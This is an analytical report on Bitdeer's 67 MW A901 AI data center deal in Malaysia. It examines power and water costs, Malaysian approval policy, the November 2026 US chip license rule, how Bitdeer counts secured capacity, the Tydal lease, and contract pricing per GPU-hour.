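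Singapore now approves new sites that meet its sustainability requirements. These terms may work for smaller operators but are less practical for the largest cloud companies, so *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from AMRO, a research office that monitors Asian economies, saw no major threat to Johor. Building in Singapore is also expensive. TechNode Global, citing Cushman & Wakefield's cost guide for 2026, puts a mid-range data center there at $14.4 million per megawatt, second only to Japan in the region. At that price, a 67 MW campus would cost about $965 million, excluding chips.

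In 2024, Cushman & Wakefield attributed Malaysia's growth partly to how quickly its developers built and to infrastructure that was ready for use (Retalk Asia, 2024).

A site near Singapore can use the city's undersea cables and serve businesses there with little delay. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal from Johor reaches Singapore almost at once, and one from Kuala Lumpur takes about two milliseconds. The difference hardly matters for an AI model that takes several seconds to answer, so an AI data center can be farther from Singapore than, say, a financial trading system.

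Estimates of the market's size vary widely because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Johor, operating in mid-2026 (Cushman & Wakefield) | 1,110 |
| Johor, under construction or planned (Cushman & Wakefield) | 3,088 |
| Johor, planned total (the property consultancy JLL) | 7,000 |
| Malaysia, maximum demand of 117 data centers (trade minister) | 23,500 |

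The last figure comes from Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, as cited in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). It is the most power the sites could draw together, and their actual use is far lower.

Bitdeer has not said exactly where A901 is, but as a new hub it is probably outside Johor. The most likely location is the Klang Valley, the urban region around Kuala Lumpur, because AMRO's list of future sites has only 36 MW of capacity outside those two areas, about half of what A901 needs. This evidence is weak because AMRO's list is probably out of date or incomplete. Its figure for operating capacity in Johor is barely a third of Cushman & Wakefield's.

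### What the electricity would cost

If the equipment at A901 ran at its full 67 MW all year, it would use about 587 gigawatt-hours of electricity (67 MW × 8,760 hours). Tenaga Nasional, the main utility in Peninsular Malaysia, has an average base tariff of 0.454 ringgit per kilowatt-hour from July 2025 to the end of 2027. At that rate, the electricity would cost about 266 million ringgit, or $66 million, a year.

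This estimate leaves out cooling and other overhead. If these added 25%, consumption would rise to 734 GWh and the bill to about $82 million. However, GPUs rarely run at full power all the time, which would lower both figures.

The tariff is an average for all of Tenaga's customers. A data center's rate depends on its connection voltage, peak demand and total use, so the bill could be quite different. Each one-sen difference per kilowatt-hour changes the annual bill by about $1.4 million, before overhead.

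Even so, electricity is a modest cost for an AI cloud provider. If A901 held 28,440 GPUs, as it might, a $66 million annual electricity bill would come to about 26 cents per GPU-hour. In September, Bitdeer AI was earning roughly $2.40 an hour for each GPU in use. A tariff increase that could ruin a bitcoin mine would therefore do much less harm to this business.

### Grid supply and renewable power

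Getting enough power can be harder than paying for it. Malaysia's data centers could draw 23,500 MW, more than the Peninsular grid's 2024 peak demand of about 20,000 MW. Utilities have to plan for reserved power even if nobody uses it, and may turn away other customers to keep it available.

In October 2026, Johari told parliament that data center operators would have to pay for power they reserve but do not use. The government wants to stop them from reserving supply unnecessarily, according to The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026). Some operators may still reserve too much. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators reserve large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, because the possible profit can exceed the penalty for not using it.

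The operator of A901 would normally hold the agreement with the utility. If Bitdeer AI's chips arrived late, the operator could owe money for unused power and would probably try to pass on the cost.

Coal and natural gas generate most of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity. Data centers run day and night, so powering one through an ordinary grid connection in practice means burning more of both. Companies that want cleaner power can use the Corporate Renewable Energy Supply Scheme, which lets large customers buy electricity from renewable developers and receive it through Tenaga's grid.

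The first contract under the scheme went to the data center operator DayOne, which reserved up to 500 MW for 21 years (DayOne, 2025). A year later, DayOne signed further agreements covering about 1,500 MW of peak solar capacity and 2.2 GWh of batteries (DayOne, 2026). Solar panels in Malaysia average about 15% of their peak output over a year, so 1,500 MW of panels supply about 225 MW on average.

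By the same arithmetic, A901 would need about 450 MW of solar panels to match its yearly consumption, excluding overhead. Without large batteries, it would still rely on the grid on most nights. A battery system the size of DayOne's could run 67 MW of equipment for about 33 hours.

New projects in Johor must show where their electricity will come from, and renewable power is increasingly a condition of approval, according to AsiaOne. One operator, Bridge Data Centres, says solar already supplies more than half of the power for its Johor operations.

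### Water

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water. Johor's 19 operating data centers use 21.3 million liters of treated water a day, or 1.05% of the state's output, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). The state approved less than a third of the 73.1 million liters they had requested. Officials blamed drought and El Niño for falling water levels in the state's reservoirs.

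Dividing Johor's total by its 1,110 MW of operating capacity gives about 19,000 liters a day per megawatt. At that rate, A901 would use about 1.3 million liters a day. Malaysia's central bank compares the water use of a 50 MW data center to that of 2,200 households, which implies nearly 3,000 households for A901. If each household used 900 liters a day, A901 would use about 2.7 million liters a day, about twice the first estimate.

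Actual water use depends on how A901's operator releases the heat outdoors. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water, while chillers and dry coolers use little. A site can also use recycled water. ZDATA, a Chinese operator in Johor, told Reuters that its data center uses only treated wastewater.

Johor's average may hide large differences between sites, and local shortages can be serious even when the statewide share looks small. In October, Johari said states sometimes approve data centers without considering how much water is available (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

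### How Malaysia approves data centers

A developer needs approval from more than one level of government. Local councils approve building plans. In Johor, a state data center committee also controls approvals and looks closely at every applicant's plans for resources, especially water. A lawyer described this process in W.Media's *To ban, or not to ban, that is the question for Malaysia*.

Malaysia's federal trade and digital ministries jointly lead a Data Centre Task Force. In July 2025, they announced a national framework for the industry, to take effect that October, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia new data centre framework and GBI tool* (2025). The trade ministry also has guidelines for sustainable data centers, which accompany a tax incentive scheme for digital investment, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MITI Publishes Guidelines for Sustainable Development of Data Centre* explains.

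In February 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia had limited approvals for non-AI data centers over the previous one to two years. He cited their rising use of energy and water, and said that projects bringing advanced technology and AI win approval easily, according to W.Media's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers* (2026). Amin's *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns* (2026) reports that Anwar acknowledged AI data centers also need a great deal of power and cooling. The policy therefore makes more sense as a choice about which projects should get scarce power and water than as a way to save them.

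It is less clear how strictly officials apply the policy. The lawyer who spoke to W.Media knew of no blanket ban and had not seen an emphasis on approving only AI projects. Officials probably decide case by case, which makes approval harder for a developer to predict than it would be under a written rule.

In late 2025, Johor explicitly banned two categories of data centers that can need up to 50 million liters of water a day. Selangor, the state that surrounds Kuala Lumpur, has no ban but checks proposals against international standards for energy and water efficiency. It also requires 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems, because state officials believe data centers have brought little benefit to the local economy.

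Residents have objected as well. A data center complex in southern Johor drew the country's first protests of this kind, AsiaOne reported.

The industry is mostly concerned about delay and cost. JLL found that 57% of data center projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025. Causes included opposition from residents, grid connections and equipment. An analyst at Savills, another property consultancy, said tighter scrutiny might send investment elsewhere in the region and that interest in Thailand was already growing. The research firm BMI expects larger, well-funded companies to gain from Malaysia's preference for big AI projects, because smaller ones will find it harder to enter the market, according to The Star's *Malaysia prioritising high-value Ai data centre, says BMI* (2026).

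A901 is well placed under these rules because it is an AI project, its estimated water use is far below the level that Johor bans, and it is probably outside Johor. Delivery is due to start in early 2027, so A901's operator must already have had most of its approvals when Bitdeer AI signed.

The government expects to present a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill to the cabinet in 2027, covering energy, water and benefits for the local economy, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). Such a law could affect how the campus runs by adding reporting duties or efficiency standards for sites that are already open.

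### The US license rule of November 2026

The United States has barred companies in China from directly importing its most advanced AI chips since 2022. Until November 2026, those companies could legally rent the same chips in another country. The US Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Southeast Asia became a popular place for Chinese companies to rent chips.

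A Chinese company could not avoid the chip controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Officials confirmed earlier in 2026 that sales anywhere in the world required a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The same restriction applies to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo.

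The new rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes further. It requires a license to send chips to data centers that supply a significant amount of computing to companies from the restricted countries. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion high.

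| Headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent | Requirement for chips going to Malaysia |
|---|---|
| United States | Exempt from the new country requirement if the exporter meets reporting rules |
| China, Macau or another restricted country | License required, as in the rest of the world |
| Elsewhere, including Singapore | License required since November 19, 2026 |

On this wording, the racks that Bitdeer AI buys for A901 need a license. Racks already in Malaysia would also need one if another company transferred them to Bitdeer AI, because the rule covers transfers within the country. A 30-day exception covers some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect, but it expires before the first scheduled delivery of space at A901. Some of the racks Bitdeer had bought by October may have arrived in time.

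The United States may well grant export licenses to a cloud provider with acceptable customers. But an application takes time, and the first halls at A901 are due within months. If the operator handed over the halls on schedule but before the chips were licensed, Bitdeer AI could be paying for space it couldn't use. A US-headquartered competitor could install its own chips in the same building without that wait.

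### What an operator has to show

An operator first has to trace the chip buyer's ownership up to the ultimate parent company and identify where that parent has its headquarters. Buying through a local subsidiary does not change which headquarters counts. A Malaysian company with a Singaporean parent falls in the table's last row, and one with a Chinese parent falls in the row above.

The exporter has to know where the chips will go and who will hold them. At A901, Bitdeer AI would own or control the racks, and another company would run the building. The location and holder matter because selling the racks or handing them to a new holder within Malaysia could require another license.

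The hardest part is finding out who will use the chips. Data centers and chip exporters must check whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. They also need to know who ultimately gets the computing power, because a customer might resell it to a Chinese company. The remote-access requirement depends on what a company "knows", but US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator can't protect itself by avoiding questions.

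The rule sets a computing threshold of 12 million total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

A GB300 rack performs about 1.1 million trillion four-bit operations per second, which gives it 4.4 million TPP, so the third rack would cross the limit. A full A901 might have 395 racks, so renting less than 1% of them to companies from restricted countries would be enough to trigger the requirement. Any contract large enough to matter to A901's finances would be well above the limit.

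Spreading the racks over several sites may not help. The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work as a single system. If Bitdeer AI connected A901 to its Johor sites in this way, three racks in different buildings could count together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating equipment that serves restricted customers from the rest.

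If a data center starts providing computing above the threshold to companies from restricted countries after its chips arrive, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer has to get a license. Data centers that did this before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because the bureau does not see the same security threat in them.

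Parts of the rule may still change. The bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and how it combines sites. The firm also calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

### Malaysia's own chip controls

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for US-origin AI chips leaving or passing through the country. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment. Bitdeer AI does not need this permit to import racks for use at A901, but it would need one to move them later to a data center in another country or sell them to a foreign buyer.

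Johari also said in November that operators should comply with the new US restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 24, the United States put Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Three of the seven were listed under Malaysia. US and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

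Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data center operators not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide services to them. Such a notice would apply to A901's operator as the landlord and to Bitdeer AI as a cloud provider, so each has a reason to check the other's customers.

Malaysia has a practical reason to enforce US rules, because the US bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Much of the 123.5 billion ringgit ($30 billion) of data center and cloud investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026 depends on access to Nvidia's chips. Data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of all the investment it approved in that period.

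Malaysia is also considering a law that would let the government monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). One idea is to look for smuggling by comparing a site's power use with the chips it is supposed to have. Removing 100 racks from a full A901 would reduce its maximum demand by about 17 MW.

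But power use also falls when customers have less work for the chips, so a site running at 75% of its usual load could look as though a quarter of its racks had been removed. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* raises this problem and points to the lack of physical audits. Inspectors who counted racks and checked serial numbers would have much stronger evidence.

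The US rule is already making lenders and investors more cautious. Projects that rely on Chinese demand are the most exposed, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that these projects and those with no clear way to comply could have trouble raising money. The former project manager who described operators' power reservations thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed in Southeast Asia might never be built. He is anonymous, and his forecast was the gloomiest in the article. But if he is even partly right, data center space in Malaysia could become cheaper just after Bitdeer AI committed to A901 for 10 years.

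## What the 273.5 megawatts of secured capacity includes

The 273.5 MW that Bitdeer counted after signing for A901 probably consists of 165.3 MW in Malaysia and 108.2 MW in Norway and the United States. Very little of it was running at the end of July 2026, when the only AI cloud site Bitdeer listed as online was a 2 MW facility in Cyberjaya. The total excludes the company's 121 MW lease at Tydal in Norway, where Bitdeer is the landlord.

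### What Bitdeer counts as secured

Bitdeer counts AI cloud capacity as secured if it owns the capacity or holds it under a data center services agreement that both sides have signed. The operator may still be building the site, and Bitdeer AI may not have bought chips for it or found customers.

A901 raised the total by exactly 67 MW, so Bitdeer counted the whole campus when it signed, months before the operator was due to hand over the first space. It did not reduce the figure to allow for possible delays or for the part of the campus due only in the second quarter of 2027.

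Secured capacity generates no revenue until it has power, working GPUs and paying customers. Customers can commit to capacity before it has power, as they did for all of A102. According to EconoTimes, Bitdeer gives a similar warning about its backlog, its estimate of future revenue from signed contracts.

Progress is much lower when measured by installed chips. The 4,328 GPUs Bitdeer AI had at the end of September would need about 10 MW at the power per GPU planned for A201, or less than 4% of the secured 273.5 MW.

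Most of those GPUs probably run in rented space that is missing from Bitdeer's list of sites, since the 2 MW in Cyberjaya has room for only about 850 of them at the same ratio. The accounts support this. Only $4.0 million of Bitdeer's $16.3 million in AI cloud costs in the second quarter of 2026 was depreciation (the gradual write-off of equipment) and share-based pay. A company that owned all its chips and buildings would normally have much more depreciation. Bitdeer also said its "AI cloud service fee" had increased.

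The secured total must leave out sites that Bitdeer owns but has not assigned to AI cloud, because its site in Rockdale, Texas, alone has 563 MW, about twice that total. Bitdeer could therefore raise the total by assigning a site it already has to AI cloud. It is in the early stages of assessing such a change at Molde, an 84 MW bitcoin mine in Norway. If overhead takes the same share of power at Molde as at Tydal, the switch would add about 76 MW, more than A901 added, without Bitdeer having to sign a new agreement.

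### Three agreements in less than two months

Bitdeer AI more than doubled its secured capacity between mid-September and the end of October 2026, entirely through agreements in Malaysia. The Datatech Times reported the first agreement, for A202 in Johor, on September 15. The first row of the table below is September's total without A202, and the last row is that total plus A103.

| Step | Capacity added (MW) | Secured total (MW) | Share of 350 MW target |
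|---|---|---|---|
| Before A202 | – | 141.4 | 40% |
| A202, September | 65.1 | 206.5 | 59% |
| A901, October | 67 | 273.5 | 78% |
| A103, October | 60 | 333.5 | 95% |

The target is for delivered capacity, so the last column does not measure progress toward it. The share rose from 40% to 95% without any of the three new sites opening.

The "about 332 IT MW" in Bitdeer's third-quarter results is 1.5 MW less than the last total in the table. The company does not appear to have explained the difference. It may have stopped counting the 2 MW site in Cyberjaya, which would leave 331.5 MW, or about 332.

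### The Malaysian sites and the location of A102

Before A901, Bitdeer AI had four known sites in Malaysia, with capacities of 2, 9.5, 21.7 and 65.1 MW. They add up to 98.3 MW, and A901 brings the company's total in the country to 165.3 MW.

Bitdeer's list from the end of July indicates that A102 is in Cyberjaya. It includes a 9.5 MW site there and a separate 21.7 MW site in Johor Bahru, so w.media was probably wrong to put A102 in Johor. The mix-up may have started with the press release about A102's second customer contract, in which Bitdeer also discussed the Johor Bahru site, where it was looking for customers next.

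A102 also seems to be slightly delayed. In the July list, Bitdeer expected it to be ready for service in the fourth quarter of 2026, but by September w.media was reporting that it would receive power in the first quarter of 2027.

Malaysia accounts for 60% of the 273.5 MW, or 68% if A103 is included. The US license requirement that took effect in November therefore affects new chips for most of Bitdeer AI's planned capacity. The requirement for chips going to high-risk countries does not cover Norway or the United States.

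### The Norwegian and American sites

If Bitdeer counted all four earlier Malaysian sites, 108.2 MW of the September total was outside Malaysia. The company says the other two countries are Norway and the United States but does not appear to have published a breakdown by site. The most likely candidates are three places where it used to mine bitcoin: part of Tydal, and its sites in Knoxville, Tennessee, and Wenatchee, Washington.

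The part of Tydal in question is the third phase, two data halls with 47 MW of gross capacity that Bitdeer plans to finish in the second half of 2027. The July list gives their future use as colocation or AI cloud, while *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026), from the Norwegian technology news site Digi.no, reports that the Tydal subsidiary has set the 47 MW aside for Bitdeer's own AI business.

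Knoxville and Wenatchee, the only American sites on the list that Bitdeer intends purely for AI cloud, are both behind their original schedules. In November 2025, Bitdeer planned to convert 10 MW at Knoxville and all 13 MW at Wenatchee by the end of 2026, according to TipRanks' *Bitdeer mines 511 bitcoins in October*. The Knoxville project grew to 37 MW in January and 86 MW by the summer, and Bitdeer now expects to complete it in the third quarter of 2027. The Wenatchee project has no completion date because of a planned redesign, but the company has applied for a building permit.

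Bitdeer's other large American sites seem unlikely to be part of the total. Rockdale was still under evaluation in July. The 300 MW site in Weathersfield, Ohio, is due to receive power in the fourth quarter of 2028, after the deadline for the 350 MW target. Bitdeer lists Clarington, Ohio, for colocation and mining, and a lawsuit by a neighboring company may delay its power and construction. Each site would also account for far more than 108 MW.

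| Country | Site | Capacity (MW) | Bitdeer's position | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Existing Cyberjaya facility | 2 | Unclear | Online |
| Malaysia | A102, Cyberjaya | 9.5 | Unclear | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Malaysia | A201, Johor | 21.7 | Tenant for 10 years | Handover in first quarter of 2027 |
| Malaysia | A202, Johor | 65.1 | Probably a tenant | By early 2028, if it meets the target |
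| Malaysia | A901, third hub | 67 | Customer for 10 years | First half of 2027 |
| Norway | Tydal, third phase | 47 gross | Own site | Second half of 2027 |
| United States | Knoxville | 86 gross | Own site | Third quarter of 2027 |
| United States | Wenatchee | 13 gross | Own site | No current date |

The last three sites would have to supply 108.2 MW of IT capacity from 146 MW of gross capacity, or 74%. That is plausible overall, but the split between the countries is less certain. The leased part of Tydal turns 91% of its gross power into IT capacity. At that rate, the third phase would provide about 43 MW, leaving 65 MW to come from the two American sites' 99 MW of gross capacity. About a third of those sites' power would then have to go to cooling, other overhead and reserves, which seems high for new liquid-cooled data centers, even in places with hotter summers than Norway's.

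The figures are more plausible if Bitdeer leaves out Wenatchee, which has no completion date. Knoxville would then supply 65 MW from 86 MW, or 76%. The total could also include some of the rented space where Bitdeer AI already runs GPUs, and then Bitdeer's own sites would have to supply less. The 108.2 MW is therefore fairly reliable as a remainder, but the list of sites that supply it is partly a guess.

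A901 is due before any of the three sites Bitdeer is converting itself, partly because each redesign at Knoxville and Wenatchee has caused delays.

### The Tydal lease

At Tydal, Bitdeer is the landlord, the reverse of its role at A901. It expects $4.7 billion over 16 years from its tenant, Volta Tydal AS, an average of about $294 million a year. That is more than three times what its whole AI cloud business was earning at its third-quarter pace, and Bitdeer doesn't have to buy any GPUs to get it.

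The contract is a "modified gross lease", according to w.media. The rent in such a lease covers some of the building's running costs, and the tenant pays the rest separately, in a split the two sides negotiate. Bitdeer's profit depends heavily on that split, particularly on who pays for electricity, so the $4.7 billion is a guide only to its revenue.

Digi.no gave the value of the lease as 55 billion kroner, which looks like a mistake. At the exchange rate used elsewhere in the article, $4.7 billion is about 45 billion kroner. Its figure of 76 billion kroner for the lease with the eight-year extension matches the $8 billion that Bitdeer expects.

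#### Volta and its customer

The tenant's parent, Volta Infrastructure, is based in Singapore, like Bitdeer, and develops, finances, builds and runs AI data centers. Digi.no, citing Bloomberg, reported that Volta had raised $300 million in venture capital and secured another $5 billion in financing. Dell will supply the computing equipment, and Volta's customer will be an American AI lab that Bitdeer is not allowed to name. The data center's chairman, Haakon Bryhni, said the site was designed for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

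The lab will pay Volta for computing, and Volta will pay Bitdeer for the building. At A901, Bitdeer AI is in Volta's position.

The lease took effect only after Volta completed certain arrangements with customers and suppliers. When Bitdeer (2026) announced on June 29 that its subsidiary had signed the lease, it warned that these arrangements were outside its control and might never be completed. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Signs Conditional Lease for Norway AI Data Center Site*, Bitdeer expected the lease to take effect within a month and withheld the tenant's name, the capacity, the length and the price until then. It published the main terms in early August, about five weeks after signing.

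An executed agreement can therefore still fall through. Bitdeer counts capacity as secured once an agreement is executed, so a services agreement with unmet conditions would apparently count in full. It is unknown whether the A901 agreement had any such conditions. Bitdeer AI does not appear to have announced a customer for the campus when it signed, whereas the Tydal lease could not take effect until Volta had completed its customer arrangements.

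#### How safe the rent is

The rent depends on the tenant, Volta Tydal AS, being able to pay it. Volta Tydal AS is a subsidiary, and its parent normally would not have to pay its debts unless it had guaranteed them. Even with a guarantee, $4.7 billion is almost 16 times the venture capital that Volta has reportedly raised. The AI lab may be much stronger financially, but its contract is with Volta. If the lab left, Volta would still owe the rent and would need another customer to cover it.

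Landlords often deal with this risk by asking for a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the landlord up to a set amount if the tenant fails to pay. The landlord can collect from the bank without first winning a lawsuit against the tenant. But the amount usually covers only part of a long lease, enough to give the landlord time to find another tenant. Bitdeer's chief executive, Jihan Wu, named JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs among the partners at Tydal. He did not describe either bank's role in the statement that Digi.no quoted, so their being partners does not show that a bank guarantees the rent.

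Bitdeer also has to finish the building before it can collect the full rent. Finviz's *Bitdeer engages DCI to finalise development of Norways largest AI data center* reports that it has removed the mining machines and hired an outside firm, DCI, to complete the development. The first phase is due at the end of 2026 and the second in the first quarter of 2027. In August, Bitdeer still needed about $500 million for the site and planned to borrow against the lease, according to *Bitdeer Tripled Its Mining Revenue, Lost Money on Every Line*, an article on its second-quarter results. That was roughly all the cash it had at the end of June, and about 20 months of average rent.

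#### Why the lease is outside the AI cloud total

The secured AI cloud total cannot include the 121 MW at Tydal. In September that total was 206.5 MW, including 86.8 MW at A201 and A202. Adding Tydal to those two gives 207.8 MW, which exceeds the total even before counting A102 and the American sites. The third-quarter highlights published by 24/7 Wall St. also list Tydal's 121 MW separately from the 332 MW.

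In its August announcement, Bitdeer described the 350 MW target as "AI Cloud data center capacity" in the main text, but as "AI-ready data center capacity" in the company profile at the end, which could include space leased to other companies. However, with Tydal included, Bitdeer would have had about 453 MW by November, far above the target it was still working toward.

The same megawatts can still appear in two companies' announcements. Volta could describe the 121 MW at Tydal as secured, while Bitdeer describes it as leased out. The operator of A901 could likewise report signed leases for the 67 MW that Bitdeer AI counts as secured. Anyone adding up such announcements to estimate upcoming AI capacity would count both sites twice.

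## How much of the capacity customers have committed to buy

Customers have committed to buy about 25 MW, or roughly 9%, of the 273.5 MW that Bitdeer counted as secured after signing for A901. Their contracts are for A102 and A201, two Malaysian sites that have not opened yet. Bitdeer does not appear to have announced a customer for A901 by early December 2026.

The company also reports a pipeline of possible deals worth more than $10 billion and a backlog of about $2.9 billion. Its AI cloud business took in $20.4 million in the third quarter. These figures differ so much partly because they cover deals at different stages and over different periods.

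### From pipeline to revenue

Suppose a customer is negotiating a five-year contract worth $400 million. Bitdeer counts the $400 million in its pipeline. When the customer signs, the deal becomes an offtake commitment and the amount moves to the backlog. Once service starts, the contract adds about $80 million to the run rate, which is annualized revenue from current GPU orders. Bitdeer then records about $20 million of revenue each quarter, and the backlog shrinks by the same amount.

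| Measure | Bitdeer's latest figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Above $10 billion | Unsigned deals, over the full length of each |
| Offtake commitments at A102 and A201 | Over $2.5 billion | Signed contracts, over five years |
| Backlog | About $2.9 billion | All signed contracts, over their remaining terms |
| Run rate | About $86 million | Current GPU orders, over one year |
| Recognized revenue | $20.4 million | Services supplied in the third quarter of 2026 |

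Adding these figures together would count some of the money twice. For example, the backlog already includes the A102 and A201 commitments and most of what current customers will pay over the next year.

Most of Bitdeer AI's backlog comes from five-year contracts that haven't started. The run rate must leave those contracts out, because A102 and A201 alone would bring in about $500 million a year. So although the backlog is 34 times the run rate, it doesn't represent 34 years of sales.

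AI cloud revenue rose 46%, from $14.0 million in the second quarter to $20.4 million in the third. In the second quarter, the direct costs of the AI cloud business exceeded its revenue by $2.3 million, according to Bitdeer's results.

Bitdeer also reports utilization, the share of its installed GPUs with orders. It rose from 92% at the end of August to 95% at the end of September, while the fleet stayed the same size. EconoTimes notes that Bitdeer counts internal orders too, so outside customers may be renting less than 95% of the fleet.

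Utilization rose by three percentage points, or about 130 GPUs, but the run rate did not rise. At the fleet's average price, those GPUs would have added almost $3 million a year. Bitdeer may have used some of them itself, though rounding or lower prices could also explain the difference.

### The A102 and A201 contracts

On August 19, 2026, Bitdeer AI announced a $400 million commitment for about half of the A102 site. On August 31, Bitdeer (2026) said it had sold the rest and expected total revenue of over $800 million. The customer or customers signed both commitments before the site had power.

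On September 29, Bitdeer said customers had committed to buy more than 70% of the planned capacity at its 21.7 MW A201 site. It expects these agreements to bring in more than $1.7 billion over five years.

The backlog rose by $2 billion, from $900 million in August to $2.9 billion at the end of September. A201 accounts for at least $1.7 billion of the increase. The other $300 million could come from smaller contracts, or the A201 total could be well above the minimum Bitdeer gave.

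Customers of the existing fleet seem to have much shorter contracts. If August's $900 million already included all of A102, less than $100 million was left for everything else, or about 14 months of revenue at the current run rate. Bitdeer AI may therefore have to renew or replace many of its current contracts while it opens the new sites.

Bitdeer described the first A102 customer as "of high credit quality" but did not give its name or credit rating. When it announced the second A102 contract, it did not describe the buyer, so the same company could have taken both halves. Bitdeer also does not appear to have named the A201 customers or said how many there are.

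Retainna Lin, Bitdeer's vice president of AI cloud, said the company entered a competition for the first A102 contract later than other providers and "delivered ahead of them". A102 had no power at the time, so she can't have meant that the full service was running. She may have meant a trial system or a firm delivery plan. Either way, speed seems to have helped Bitdeer AI win the contract, and opening late would be especially damaging with a customer who chose it for its speed.

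The buyers' ownership also matters, because serving companies from restricted countries requires a US license above a certain threshold. Even half of A102 has room for about 28 GB300 racks, which is far above that threshold, and good credit does not exempt a customer from the rule.

### Revenue per megawatt and per GPU-hour

At A102, $800 million over five years is about $17 million per megawatt per year, the same rate as the first contract alone. At A201, $1.7 billion over five years is $340 million a year. Customers have committed to buy about 15.2 MW there (70% of 21.7 MW), so each megawatt brings in about $22 million a year.

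Seventy percent of the 9,216 GPUs planned for A201 is about 6,450, which could run for 56.5 million GPU-hours a year. The implied price is therefore about $6.00 per GPU-hour:

$340 million ÷ (6,451 GPUs × 8,760 hours) = $6.02

This calculation assumes that customers pay for every hour, whether or not they use the chips. The result also depends on how much of A201 they have reserved, since "more than 70%" could mean 71% or 80%. At 80%, the same revenue would imply about $5.30 an hour.

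Providers rarely publish five-year prices for GB300 racks, so $6.00 is hard to compare with the market in late 2026. Cloud providers' advertised hourly prices are a poor guide because they are mostly for short rentals and tend to be higher. The best available comparison is with Bitdeer AI's other prices. In August, the company valued its pipeline at more than $2 billion for about 24.5 MW, which gives another price estimate if those deals were also for five years.

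| Basis | Revenue per megawatt per year | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Installed fleet, September 2026 | $9 million if fully rented | $2.40 |
| Pipeline, August 2026 | $16 million | $4.40 |
| A102 contracts | $17 million | $4.50 |
| A201 contracts | $22 million | $6.00 |

All four rows use A201's ratio of GPUs to megawatts. The installed fleet includes older chips, which rent for less, so the fleet's $2.40 is not a market price for the GB300. That figure also assumes outside customers rent 95% of the GPUs. If they rent fewer, they are paying more for each.

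The A201 price looks high for a five-year contract. Customers who commit for that long usually expect a discount, because the chips will be several years old by the end. They would expect a further discount for paying partly in advance, as Bitdeer says its AI cloud customers generally do. Either GB300 capacity was scarce enough in September for customers to pay a premium, or the $1.7 billion covers more than the use of GPUs.

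#### How the mix of services changes the price

Bitdeer says its contract value per megawatt varies with the mix of services, the length of the contract and the site. Besides renting GPUs, a customer might pay for data storage, technical support or software for managing its models. These services raise revenue without using much more power, so dividing the contract's total value by GPU-hours overstates the rental price of the GPUs.

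Any hosting, or colocation, would raise the revenue needed from each GPU, because hosting brings in only about $2.4 million per megawatt per year at Tydal. If a tenth of the committed capacity at A201 were hosting, each GPU in the rest would have to bring in about $6.60 an hour to reach the same total.

Hosting could account for A102's lower revenue per megawatt, since Bitdeer says the building can supply both GPU cloud and hosting. If a little over a quarter of A102 were hosting and the rest earned as much per megawatt as A201, the site would bring in about $17 million per megawatt. But Bitdeer sold the two halves of A102 for about the same amount, so this explanation would require both contracts to include a similar share of hosting, which seems unlikely if the buyers were different companies.

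The difference may instead come from how Bitdeer counts megawatts. It describes A201's 21.7 MW as IT capacity but doesn't say whether A102's 9.5 MW is IT or gross capacity. If A102's figure were gross and a fifth of it went to cooling and other overhead, A102's revenue would be about $21 million per IT megawatt, close to A201's. Prices could also have risen between August and September.

### What 67 MW could bring in at these rates

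A901 would bring in about $1.1 billion a year at A102's rate, or about $1.5 billion at A201's, if Bitdeer AI rented out all 67 MW for the whole year on the same terms. These figures are not forecasts.

The amount could be much lower. At the installed fleet's rate of $2.40 an hour, A901's estimated 28,440 GPUs would bring in about $600 million a year. The GB300 should rent for more than $2.40 at first, but its price could fall toward that rate as newer chips become available. Each dollar in the hourly price adds about $250 million a year at A901.

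Unrented capacity has a similar effect. If customers rented only half the campus at A102's rate, revenue would be about $560 million a year, and Bitdeer AI might still owe the operator for the whole site.

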